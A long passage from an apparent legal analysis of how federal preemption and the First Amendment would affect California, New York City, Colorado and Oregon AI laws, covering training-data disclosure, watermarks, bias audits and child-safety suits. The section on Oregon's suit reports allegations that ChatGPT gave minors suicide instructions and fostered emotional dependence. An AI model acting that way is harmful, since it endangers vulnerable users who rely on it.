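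The act also has no statement of purpose (Thomson Reuters, 2025), so a court would turn to the legislative record, which is mostly about buyers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says that Californians could not make informed decisions about AI products without knowing what data went into them. The bill's author said that consumers could use the summaries to compare products or to make up for a product's weaknesses. The committee also cited companies' pursuit of copyrighted text as an example of careless data collection, along with the 3,226 suspected entries of child abuse material that a Stanford study found in a common image dataset.

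SB 942 addresses deception through AI-generated media. When it took effect in August 2026, it required providers to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Where feasible, the mark had to identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Providers also had to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made or altered a file. The law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September, with immediate effect, and also rewrote other duties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

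The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 942* (2024) lists three dangers: nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams and election disinformation. It gives three examples. A California school district identified sixteen eighth-graders as victims of manipulated images. A company in Hong Kong lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. In New Hampshire, between 5,000 and 20,000 people received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary. These harms are serious, but none is a physical injury. A supporter quoted in Sen. Becker's office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) called the act a victory for "digital safety and consumer trust". Either side could use that description in court.

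### Cigarette warnings and cigarette lies

The Supreme Court has classified disclosure duties before, in lawsuits against cigarette companies. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965. In 1969 it barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the federal label.

Rose Cipollone sued three cigarette manufacturers before she died of lung cancer in 1984, and her family continued the suit. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court asked what legal duty lay behind each claim. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, concluded that federal law preempted the claim that the companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, because that duty was based on smoking and health. The claim that the companies had lied about important facts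 could proceed because it rested on a general duty not to deceive, which applies to all sellers.

Stevens drew two finer distinctions that would matter for AI. The family also argued that cheerful advertising had neutralized the federal warning. Although this sounded like a fraud claim, Stevens treated it as a claim about warnings and found it preempted. But the preemption clause covered only advertising and promotion, so if a state required companies to disclose health risks to a state agency, a claim that a company had failed to do so could proceed.

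*Altria Group v. Good* (2008) tested the distinction between rules on warnings and rules against lying. Smokers in Maine claimed that Altria's Philip Morris had deceived them by calling cigarettes "light", because people who smoke such cigarettes take deeper or more frequent puffs and can inhale as much tar as before. The company replied that the alleged lie mattered only because of its effect on health. Five justices let the suit proceed. They reasoned that Maine's statute banned deceptive trade practices in general, so the duty it imposed was not "based on smoking and health" even though the harm involved health. The four dissenters would have looked at the effect of the suit instead. None of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court, so the distinction is less secure than it was.

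Congress could write a similar clause for AI. It might require a standard notice on chatbots and forbid states from imposing other requirements "based on the risks of AI" on their labels or advertising. A state could not then require a warning that a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, and an injured user could not sue because the company omitted that warning. But if the company had falsely advertised that doctors checked the chatbot's answers, the user could very probably sue for fraud. A claim that friendly advertising made people ignore the federal notice would probably fail. A state could still require companies to report incidents to its own officials, since those reports are neither labels nor advertising.

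These predictions depend on the words "based on". Airlines have defeated consumer-fraud claims because their preemption clause covers state laws "related to" fares and services, a looser connection than "based on". If Congress used the airline wording for AI, many fraud claims could be preempted along with the warnings.

### AB 2013 and SB 942 under the three tests

The table applies the three federal statutes already used for SB 53 to these two laws and, for comparison, to an ordinary fraud suit.

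| State rule | Safety exception | Exclusive federal authority | GAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013: summarize training data | Probably falls | Probably stands | Falls |
| SB 942: put hidden marks in AI media | Uncertain | Probably stands | Uncertain |
| SB 942: offer a tool for checking media | Uncertain | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| General law: fraud suit over a false claim about training data | Stands | Stands | Stands |

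AB 2013 would be hard to defend as a safety rule. Supporters of the law have told the Ninth Circuit that it helps fight the sexual exploitation of children, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), one of the groups involved. But they made that argument after a company sued, and Woodbury's towing rule shows that such late explanations count for little. Also, none of the twelve points covers whether a dataset contains illegal images.

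SB 942 has a better claim to being a safety rule, because legislators identified people whom fake media had harmed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) named the same dangers when California revised the law. The marks are an imperfect protection against those dangers, since the committee acknowledged in 2024 that a screenshot can remove a watermark and that someone can add a false one to a real photograph. Courts don't require proof that a safety rule works, so this weakness probably wouldn't decide the case. The harder question is whether preventing humiliation, theft and election fraud counts as "safety" at all, and the trucking decisions barely help with that.

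If a federal agency had exclusive authority over frontier safety, AB 2013's focus on buyers would help it survive a preemption challenge, as California's focus on electricity costs did in the nuclear case. The act also leaves developers free to train on any data the law otherwise allows. SB 942 would probably survive too, because most deepfakes have nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the agency would regulate. Both laws would be less likely to survive if Congress gave the agency authority over AI safety in general, or over everything developers disclose.

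GAAIA would very probably preempt AB 2013, because AB 2013 requires a company to post a summary before releasing a model, and every item in that summary concerns the data used to develop it. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates what a company posts on its website, not how it develops a model. But GAAIA's sponsors and critics largely agree that it would preempt the California law. Trahan's office and the newsletter that defended GAAIA both expect the clause to cover AB 2013's rules on training data, and Bullock thinks courts would go further.

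Trahan's office also expects the draft to preempt SB 942's mandatory marks, but the text gives less support to that view. A system produces images after deployment, and a company that runs the system on its own servers can mark them with separate software, without changing the model. But anyone who downloads an open model can delete that software. A durable mark might then have to come from training, and a developer could argue that California was regulating development. A court might therefore protect developers of open models and let the state enforce the rule against everyone else. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by naming the marks in the bill.

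Congress could also regulate training-data disclosure directly. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the FTC to write rules for high-impact models (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). Whether AB 2013 could remain in force alongside those rules would depend on whether Congress let states require more disclosure than the federal rules do.

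### Could the FCC set a disclosure standard instead?

President Trump sought a federal disclosure standard without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the next day that the agency would start a proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). The order also told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law preempts state rules that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and the FTC did so in a proposed statement in July 2026 (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*). No FCC standard had displaced AB 2013 by late November 2026, when xAI was still asking a court to stop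 California from enforcing it.

The argument over the FCC's authority began before the order, in September 2025, when the agency used an inquiry about telephone and internet lines to ask whether state AI laws might obstruct those services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption*, the agency relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications services. The news site PYMNTS reported that industry groups urged the agency to read this power broadly.

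Twenty-three state attorneys general replied that their AI laws were not "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (quoted in Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and its allies also told the FCC that Congress had not authorized it to preempt state AI rules.

Unless Congress gives the FCC new authority, a court would very probably reject an FCC standard that preempted state disclosure laws for AI models. Requiring a summary of training data does not stop anyone from running a telephone network, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Section 253 also exempts state rules that are necessary to protect public safety and welfare or consumers' rights, provided they treat competitors alike. The FCC lost a similar case in 2019, when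 a federal appeals court threw out its blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency had disclaimed the power to regulate broadband in that way itself.

### The First Amendment

A state disclosure law that survives every preemption challenge can still fail under the First Amendment, because ordering a company to publish something compels it to speak. The First Amendment also limits disclosure laws passed by Congress.

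The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. A state may therefore require a business to disclose such information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

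Courts disagree about how far that rule extends. Many have applied it to factual product disclosures unrelated to misleading advertisements. Where the rule does not apply, a disclosure requirement for commercial speech must pass the *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case. The state must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

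xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put AB 2013 to these tests when it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk's xAI, represented by Clement & Murphy firm, sues California* (2025) lists four claims. Two accused the state of taking the company's trade secrets without paying for them, one challenged the law as compelled speech, and one called it unconstitutionally vague.

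The trade-secret claims depend on how much detail the state demands. Sokhansanj notes that the act covers models released before it passed, which helps xAI, because the company could not have known then that it would have to describe their data. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts summaries like those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

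Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he classed the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' output, and cited a complaint about biased data. Bernal found that this complaint came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the act itself. He also rejected the claim that the word "dataset" was too vague, because xAI had used it without difficulty throughout its own legal complaint.

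California's victory was narrow. Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought at least some consumers could probably learn something useful from the summaries. But later evidence might show that the summaries help very little or that the state demands more than it needs, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

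xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the more lenient review. On 18 November 2026 the company asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law.

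The Ninth Circuit's past decisions offer support to both sides. In 2019 the court upheld a city rule that required shops to tell customers about federal radiation guidelines for cell phones. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, because those reports went beyond existing policies and into political disputes. It has also rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals whose risks scientists dispute. A list of data sources looks more like the cell phone notice, so California will probably win this appeal. That prediction covers only the injunction request, and the company could still win later with better evidence.

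Sokhansanj and Arnold read these cases as showing that judges tend to be warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. A required warning that a model could help someone make a weapon would fit easily within a safety exception but would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a required list of datasets. SB 942's hidden marks should be fairly safe from such a challenge because they record little more than which system made a file and when. SB 53 is more vulnerable because a risk assessment requires judgment, although the company writes it in its own words and may redact trade secrets.

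California's defense of AB 2013 could also hurt the law in a later preemption case. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has told the Ninth Circuit that the law helps consumers. If Congress then preempted market rules and spared safety rules, a developer could quote that argument as evidence that AB 2013 is a market rule. Rewriting the act to require companies to assess the dangers or biases in their data might strengthen a safety or civil rights defense. But Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that requiring such assessments is harder to defend against a compelled speech challenge.

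## Bias audits and rules against algorithmic discrimination

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants in advance that it uses the software.

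### What a bias audit measures

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 600 résumés, with these results:

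| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.64 |

The ratio for Black women is 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 0.64. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. An auditor would get 0.84 by comparing only women with men and 0.81 by comparing only Black with white applicants, so either comparison alone would miss the problem. Local Law 144 requires results for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

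An impact ratio doesn't show what caused the gap. The software might penalize career breaks that have nothing to do with the job, or the applicants might differ in relevant experience. Local Law 144 also sets no passing score, so the employer could publish the 0.64 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could then cite the figure in a lawsuit under ordinary civil-rights law.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

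Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, not only measure it. Systems were high-risk if they were a substantial factor in decisions about such things as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes the act as defining algorithmic discrimination to include "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Differential treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, can arise without any such intent, for example if a tool favors applicants who live near the office and thereby excludes more people of one race.

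Developers would have had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced the risk of discrimination. Deployers would have had to adopt a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and notify the people affected. The act exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had doubts about the act, and legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 2027.

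Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" the same kinds of decision. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programs, and relies on notices to consumers and disclosures after a decision goes against them. CFO Dive reports that it removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that it also adds a rule preventing a company from using a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools. Employers in Colorado must still obey general civil-rights law, but the AI statute will mostly require them to explain what they did.

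### Is unfair treatment a safety matter?

There is a reasonable case for treating bias as a safety problem. Losing a job or a home can harm someone more than a minor road accident does, and if thousands of employers buy the same faulty tool, it can reject the same people at all of them. Testing for bias also resembles testing for other defects. A group of state attorneys general (2026) told the FTC that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug" and that AI models are not inherently unbiased.

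The opposing view is that hiring, lending and renting are ordinary business decisions. Rules on how companies make these decisions seem to regulate the terms of business, which a deregulatory statute leaves to the market. Civil-rights law already prohibits discrimination whether a manager or a machine makes the choice, so an extra rule for machines may add paperwork without protecting anyone new. Polis and Weiser also worried that different rules in each state would hold back the technology industry.

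Bias rules would probably not fit within a trucking-style safety exception, though supporters are right that the harm is serious. Courts have considered the kind of danger a rule addresses, not just its severity. They rejected Maine's public health defense of its tobacco rules and Puerto Rico's argument that preventing crime counted as motor vehicle safety. Colorado's 2024 act would have faced the further problem of its title, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

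Health care could be different. If a hospital's software underestimates how ill patients of some races are, they may die for lack of treatment, so a state rule requiring hospitals to test for that error would have a good claim to be a safety rule. A state that wanted to protect that rule should probably put it in a separate law, with evidence of medical harm, rather than in one that also covers rents and loans.

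Congress could settle the matter with a separate exception for civil rights, but what it protected would depend on the wording. An exception for "generally applicable civil-rights laws" would protect a lawsuit against an employer that discriminates, but not Local Law 144, which applies only to automated tools. An exception for "laws to prevent discrimination" would be much more likely to protect both.

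### When discrimination claims survived airline deregulation

Without such an exception, a bias rule would survive only if it fell outside the preemption clause. Several airline employees won on that ground in the 1990s, even though the airline clause covers any state law "related to" prices, routes or services.

In 1991 Delta hired 488 pilots from the bankrupt airline Pan Am. They were generally older than Delta's own pilots, and they claimed that Delta's terms on seniority, pay and retirement health benefits discriminated by age, violating New York's state and city human rights laws. Delta replied that higher labor costs would raise fares and that changing the seniority list would cause friction in the cockpit that would affect service.

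In *Abdu-Brisson v. Delta Air Lines* (1997), the Second Circuit let the pilots' claims go ahead. It reasoned that whether an airline discriminates by age, race or sex "has little or nothing to do with competition or efficiency", and that Congress had wanted to protect competition. The evidence also did not show an effect on fares, which airlines set mainly by demand, not cost. The pilots estimated that everything they sought came to about 0.86 percent of Delta's expenses for 1995. The court did not accept the argument about friction either, because Delta had argued in another motion that seniority made no difference to the company.

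The Ninth Circuit considered a safety argument against a state discrimination law in *Aloha Islandair Inc v. Tseu* (1997). The airline refused to hire Bruce Pied, a pilot with sight in only one eye, and he complained under Hawaii's law against disability discrimination. Islandair accepted that states could forbid discrimination by race or sex, but said that disability was different because it could affect safe flying, and so the airline's service. The court found the link to service too remote, because the Federal Aviation Administration had certified Pied as fit to fly and he was already flying more complex aircraft for another airline.

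Brenda Wellons, a Black reservation clerk, resigned from Northwest Airlines after a car accident because the company refused her leave and told her to reapply when she recovered. When she did, it rejected her under a policy against rehiring anyone who had left within the past year. She said it had taken back a white woman in the same position. In *Wellons v. Northwest Airlines Inc* (1999), two of three Sixth Circuit judges let her sue under Michigan law. They conceded that choosing reservation clerks is connected to airline service, but found the connection too weak for federal law to preempt her claim. The dissenting judge pointed out that an airline can operate without advertising but not without workers, yet the Supreme Court had held that federal law preempted state rules on fare advertising.

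The dissent is somewhat persuasive, and the Second Circuit relied partly on a narrower reading of "related to" that the Supreme Court has not adopted for airlines. The results still look fairly secure, because four appeals courts had reached them by 1999, counting the Eleventh Circuit's *Parise v. Delta Airlines, Inc* (1998), and they fit later decisions that let truck drivers bring employment claims.

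But these decisions would not help a state defend a bias rule as a safety rule. The Sixth Circuit wrote that an employee's race "has no arguable connection to safety". That helped Wellons because it showed how little her claim had to do with running an airline. If a statute exempted only safety rules from preemption, a company could quote the same words against the state.

### Is an audit duty as remote?

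The airline employees relied on laws that covered every employer and did not mention airlines, whereas Local Law 144 covers only automated hiring tools. If Congress preempted state laws "related to the price, availability or features of an AI model", a company could argue that an audit requirement is preempted because it expressly refers to AI and keeps a tool off the market until someone audits it.

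The employees' claims also concerned how an airline treated its own staff, not the flights it sold. A hiring tool exists to choose between people, so its selection rates are a feature of the product itself. New York City's Local Law 144 would therefore probably be preempted under such a clause, even though it regulates employers rather than software companies and lets employers use a tool whatever the audit finds. Maine's tobacco law applied to retailers, and the Supreme Court held that it regulated delivery companies. A duty like Colorado's to prevent discrimination would be at even greater risk, because it could force a developer to change the tool.

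The table compares the bias rules under the three federal statutes used for SB 53. The first statute preempts all state laws aimed at AI except safety rules for AI models.

| Rule | Safety exception | Exclusive federal authority over frontier safety | GAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: audit a hiring tool | Probably falls | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| SB 24-205, since replaced: developers must take care to prevent discrimination | Probably falls | Probably stands | Uncertain |
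| SB 26-189: notify people about automated decisions | Probably falls | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| General law: civil-rights suit over a biased tool | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Bias rules do better under the second statute because unfair hiring is not a catastrophic risk. GAAIA would leave most of them in place because employers use hiring tools after deployment, and most companies that build the tools do not train their own models. The old Colorado duty is a less clear case. Some developers could have met it with filters or instructions, but xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, said it would have to consider "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". If a court applied GAAIA based on a state law's effects, it could treat that statement as evidence that Colorado was regulating model development.

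### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI made that statement in a lawsuit against Weiser, which it filed in federal court on 9 April 2026. It did not argue preemption. Barnes & Thornburg group its claims under four parts of the Constitution.

xAI's main argument was that SB 24-205 violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok expresses and to publish disclosures. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company described developing a model as an "expressive act". That argument is stronger for a chatbot's answer to a political question than for a score an employer uses to reject applicants. As the ACLU (2026) told the FTC in a different dispute, some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not.

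xAI also said that the act was too vague, since it did not adequately define terms such as "reasonable care", and that it violated the dormant Commerce Clause by reaching any system that affected even one Colorado resident. Its remaining claim was that the exemption for increasing diversity violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

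The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and relied only on equal protection. It argued that the exemption authorized discrimination and that the rest of the act compelled it. Under the second argument, a developer that can be liable because of "statistics alone" will adjust its model until the groups get equal results. Because jobs and college places are limited, this adjustment would, in the department's view, mean deliberately disadvantaging someone else because of race or sex.

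That danger is real if a developer sets a quota for each group. But a developer can often reduce a disparity without a quota, by dropping a criterion that has no bearing on the job. The act also required reasonable care rather than equal results, and covered only "unlawful" disparities. The government's theory would also be hard to confine to AI, because federal employment law has its own disparate-impact rules. Justice Scalia warned in a 2009 case that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules are compatible with equal protection. If it decided that they are not, a state's version would be unconstitutional even if a preemption statute exempted it.

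Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on several grounds, including preemption and interstate commerce. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states. One likely reason is that the department entered the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the government join suits about equal protection. A preemption claim would also have needed a federal law that conflicted with Colorado's.

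#### The pause in enforcement

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that his order bars Colorado from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had not yet made that request. It was to do so, or amend its complaint, within 28 days after Colorado adopted implementing rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026).

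Colorado replaced the act less than three weeks later. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may have made some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on those claims. That seems right for the Justice Department's case, because the new law omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI could still argue that the required disclosures are compelled speech, or that the term "materially influence" is vague.

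The suit was still pending in October 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on rules for the new law on 26 October. LawFuel, a legal news site, interprets the pause as covering the new law as well as the old one. If so, Colorado's notice duties could begin in January 2027 without enforcement. Jena Griswold, who won the election for attorney general in November, will take over the rules and the lawsuit.

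### The theory that compliance deceives consumers

The executive order also set out a theory of preemption. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state makes a company alter a model's "truthful outputs", the company may be deceiving its customers, so the federal ban should override the state law.

The FTC issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. It reasoned that customers expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may deceive them, even if it does so to obey a state law. Its example was Colorado's act, but Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had by then removed the duty to prevent discrimination. The two sitting commissioners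 approved the proposal, and the FTC took comments until 31 July. It apparently had not adopted a final version by early December.

The theory assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate, which is only sometimes true. If a lender's model predicts repayment correctly and two groups repay at different rates, the lender can equalize its approval rates only by ignoring some of those predictions. But if a hiring tool underrates women because it learned from a company that had rarely hired them, correcting it would make it more accurate about who can do the job. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of ignoring more than a decade of research on bias in AI systems. An impact ratio alone can't distinguish the lender's case from the employer's, so neither side can assume that every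 correction has the same effect on accuracy.

The preemption argument has a gap even where a correction makes a model somewhat less accurate. The FTC acknowledged that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. A developer could then comply with both state and federal law by adjusting a hiring tool as the state required and telling its customers it had done so. The generic-drug manufacturer could not comply with both because it could not lawfully change its label.

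The FTC could argue instead that a state bias law obstructs what Congress wanted. But nothing in Congress's 1938 ban on deceptive practices suggests that it clearly intended to displace state rules on discrimination, and an FTC policy statement wouldn't supply that intent. In March, the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) told the FTC that none of the agency's AI consumer-protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, so there was no settled law for a statement to summarize. A court would have to interpret the 1938 ban for itself, and it would very probably reject the preemption argument.

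Groups that rarely agree objected to the FTC's proposal. The digital-rights organization EFF (2026) and its allies said it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually sides with business, warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). If Grok's answers are protected speech, as xAI argues, the First Amendment limits the FTC as well as Colorado.

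The theory is even weaker against Local Law 144 or SB 26-189, because an employer can audit a tool or notify an applicant without changing any outputs. A company that does adjust its models still faces some risk, since Arnold & Porter read the proposal to mean that obeying a state law would be no defense in an FTC case. The company could easily reduce that risk by telling customers what it adjusts and why.

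## Consumer protection, child safety and injury lawsuits

An ordinary civil-rights suit over biased software would survive under all three federal statutes compared so far, because it rests on a generally applicable law, meaning one that applies to AI in the same way as to everything else. The House moratorium of 2025, the White House framework, GAAIA and the July version of the FRONTIER Act all exempted such laws. If Congress preempted most other state AI rules, what states could still do about a harmful chatbot would depend largely on this exemption.

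### What makes a law general

The first thing to check is whether a statute's wording makes it general, like a ban on deception by any business, or limits it to AI, like a ban on deception by chatbot companies. In guidance she issued as Oregon's attorney general, *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company*, Rosenblum (2024) acknowledged that the state might have no laws "with the heading 'AI'". But she listed its trade-practices, privacy and equality acts among the laws that already affected companies using AI.

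A general law is still general when a state applies it to an AI company. If a state used an old fraud statute to sue a company for lying about its chatbot, it would be enforcing the same duty it enforces against car dealers, so the exemption would almost certainly protect the suit.

The answer is less clear if a state official writes a binding regulation to explain what the old statute means for AI. The state would argue that the regulation creates no new law. State attorneys general argued the same about their airline advertising guidelines and lost, although the airline statute had no exemption for general laws. A sensible test is whether the state could win the same case without the regulation. It could win if a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed doctor. It probably could not win if the company had only printed a medical warning in smaller type than the regulation required. That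 duty would apply only to AI, so a court would probably not treat it as general. Rosenblum's guidance avoids the problem because it only discusses existing duties.

A legislature might also pass a new statute that repeats an old duty for AI alone. For example, a state that already bans unlicensed therapy might pass a separate ban on unlicensed therapy by chatbots. Because the new statute applies only to AI, it is not general and would need some other exemption. Losing it would matter little if the licensing law already covers chatbots. But legislators often pass such statutes because they doubt that the old law covers AI, or because they want higher penalties.

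### Danger and deception in Oregon's suit

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI in state court on 17 November 2026 for at least $2.035 billion, testing the reach of a general law. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the complaint relies on the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses the company of two different wrongs, "endangering kids and lying to parents".

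In its deception claims, Oregon alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children and said that ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls, had fixed earlier gaps in protection. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the state says the company often fails to check.

In its danger claims, Oregon alleges that ChatGPT has given children instructions for suicide, written suicide notes for them and drawn them into emotional dependence by imitating a human companion. Oregon's complaint describes the result as "unfair, unjust, shocking, and unconscionable". Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit.

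Both sets of claims draw on tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports the results for 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. The testers sent these prompts from accounts set up for 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. ChatGPT urged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94 percent of cases. It offered a crisis or medical resource in 74 percent and named a crisis hotline in 23 percent.

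To prove deception, Oregon would have to compare those figures with OpenAI's promises. A missing hotline number makes an advertisement false only if the company claimed that ChatGPT would provide one. The state could instead try to prove that ChatGPT is dangerous, whatever OpenAI promised, but it would then have to persuade a court that a responsible company's chatbot would do better. That is close to setting a safety standard, and a general ban on unfair practices gives a judge little help in choosing one.

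GAAIA would probably let both kinds of claim proceed, because both rest on a general statute. They could fare differently under a law without that exemption:

- If Congress copied the cigarette statute and barred state requirements "based on the risks of AI" in advertising, the deception claims would probably survive. A claim that OpenAI's advertisements should have warned parents about suicide would probably fail.
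- If Congress copied the airline wording and added a safety exception, the danger claims would have the better chance. The deception claims could fail, as the fraud claims of American Airlines' customers did in *Wolens*, leaving users to enforce only what OpenAI had promised them by contract.

A state that doesn't know what Congress will write therefore has good reason to plead both.

#### When a general law reaches development

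Oregon also wants the court to order stronger age checks, clearer warnings, and parental controls that work as promised. The order on parental controls would mostly hold OpenAI to what it has already said, but the age checks could require a new product feature.

Eight other states had gone further on 14 October, when they filed separate suits under their consumer-protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court order on those terms would control frontier development more tightly than SB 53 does, but under laws that cover consumer sales in general.

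GAAIA's exemption for general laws favors the states here. OpenAI could answer that a judge's order to stop developing a model is itself state regulation of development, and that a state should not be able to get through a lawsuit what its legislature may not enact. It is unclear who would win. A court would probably prefer to avoid the question, which it could do by limiting its order to the deception it found. If one federal agency had exclusive authority over frontier safety, an order to stop development would probably be preempted, because Congress would have reserved that decision for the agency.

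States can also change products without winning a court order. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Preemption is much less likely to undo terms that a company has accepted. OpenAI replied to the October suits that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The complaint is fair, because lawsuits bind one defendant at a time, usually after someone has been hurt. But an exemption for general laws would not protect rules written for the whole AI industry from preemption.

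### Negligence and product liability

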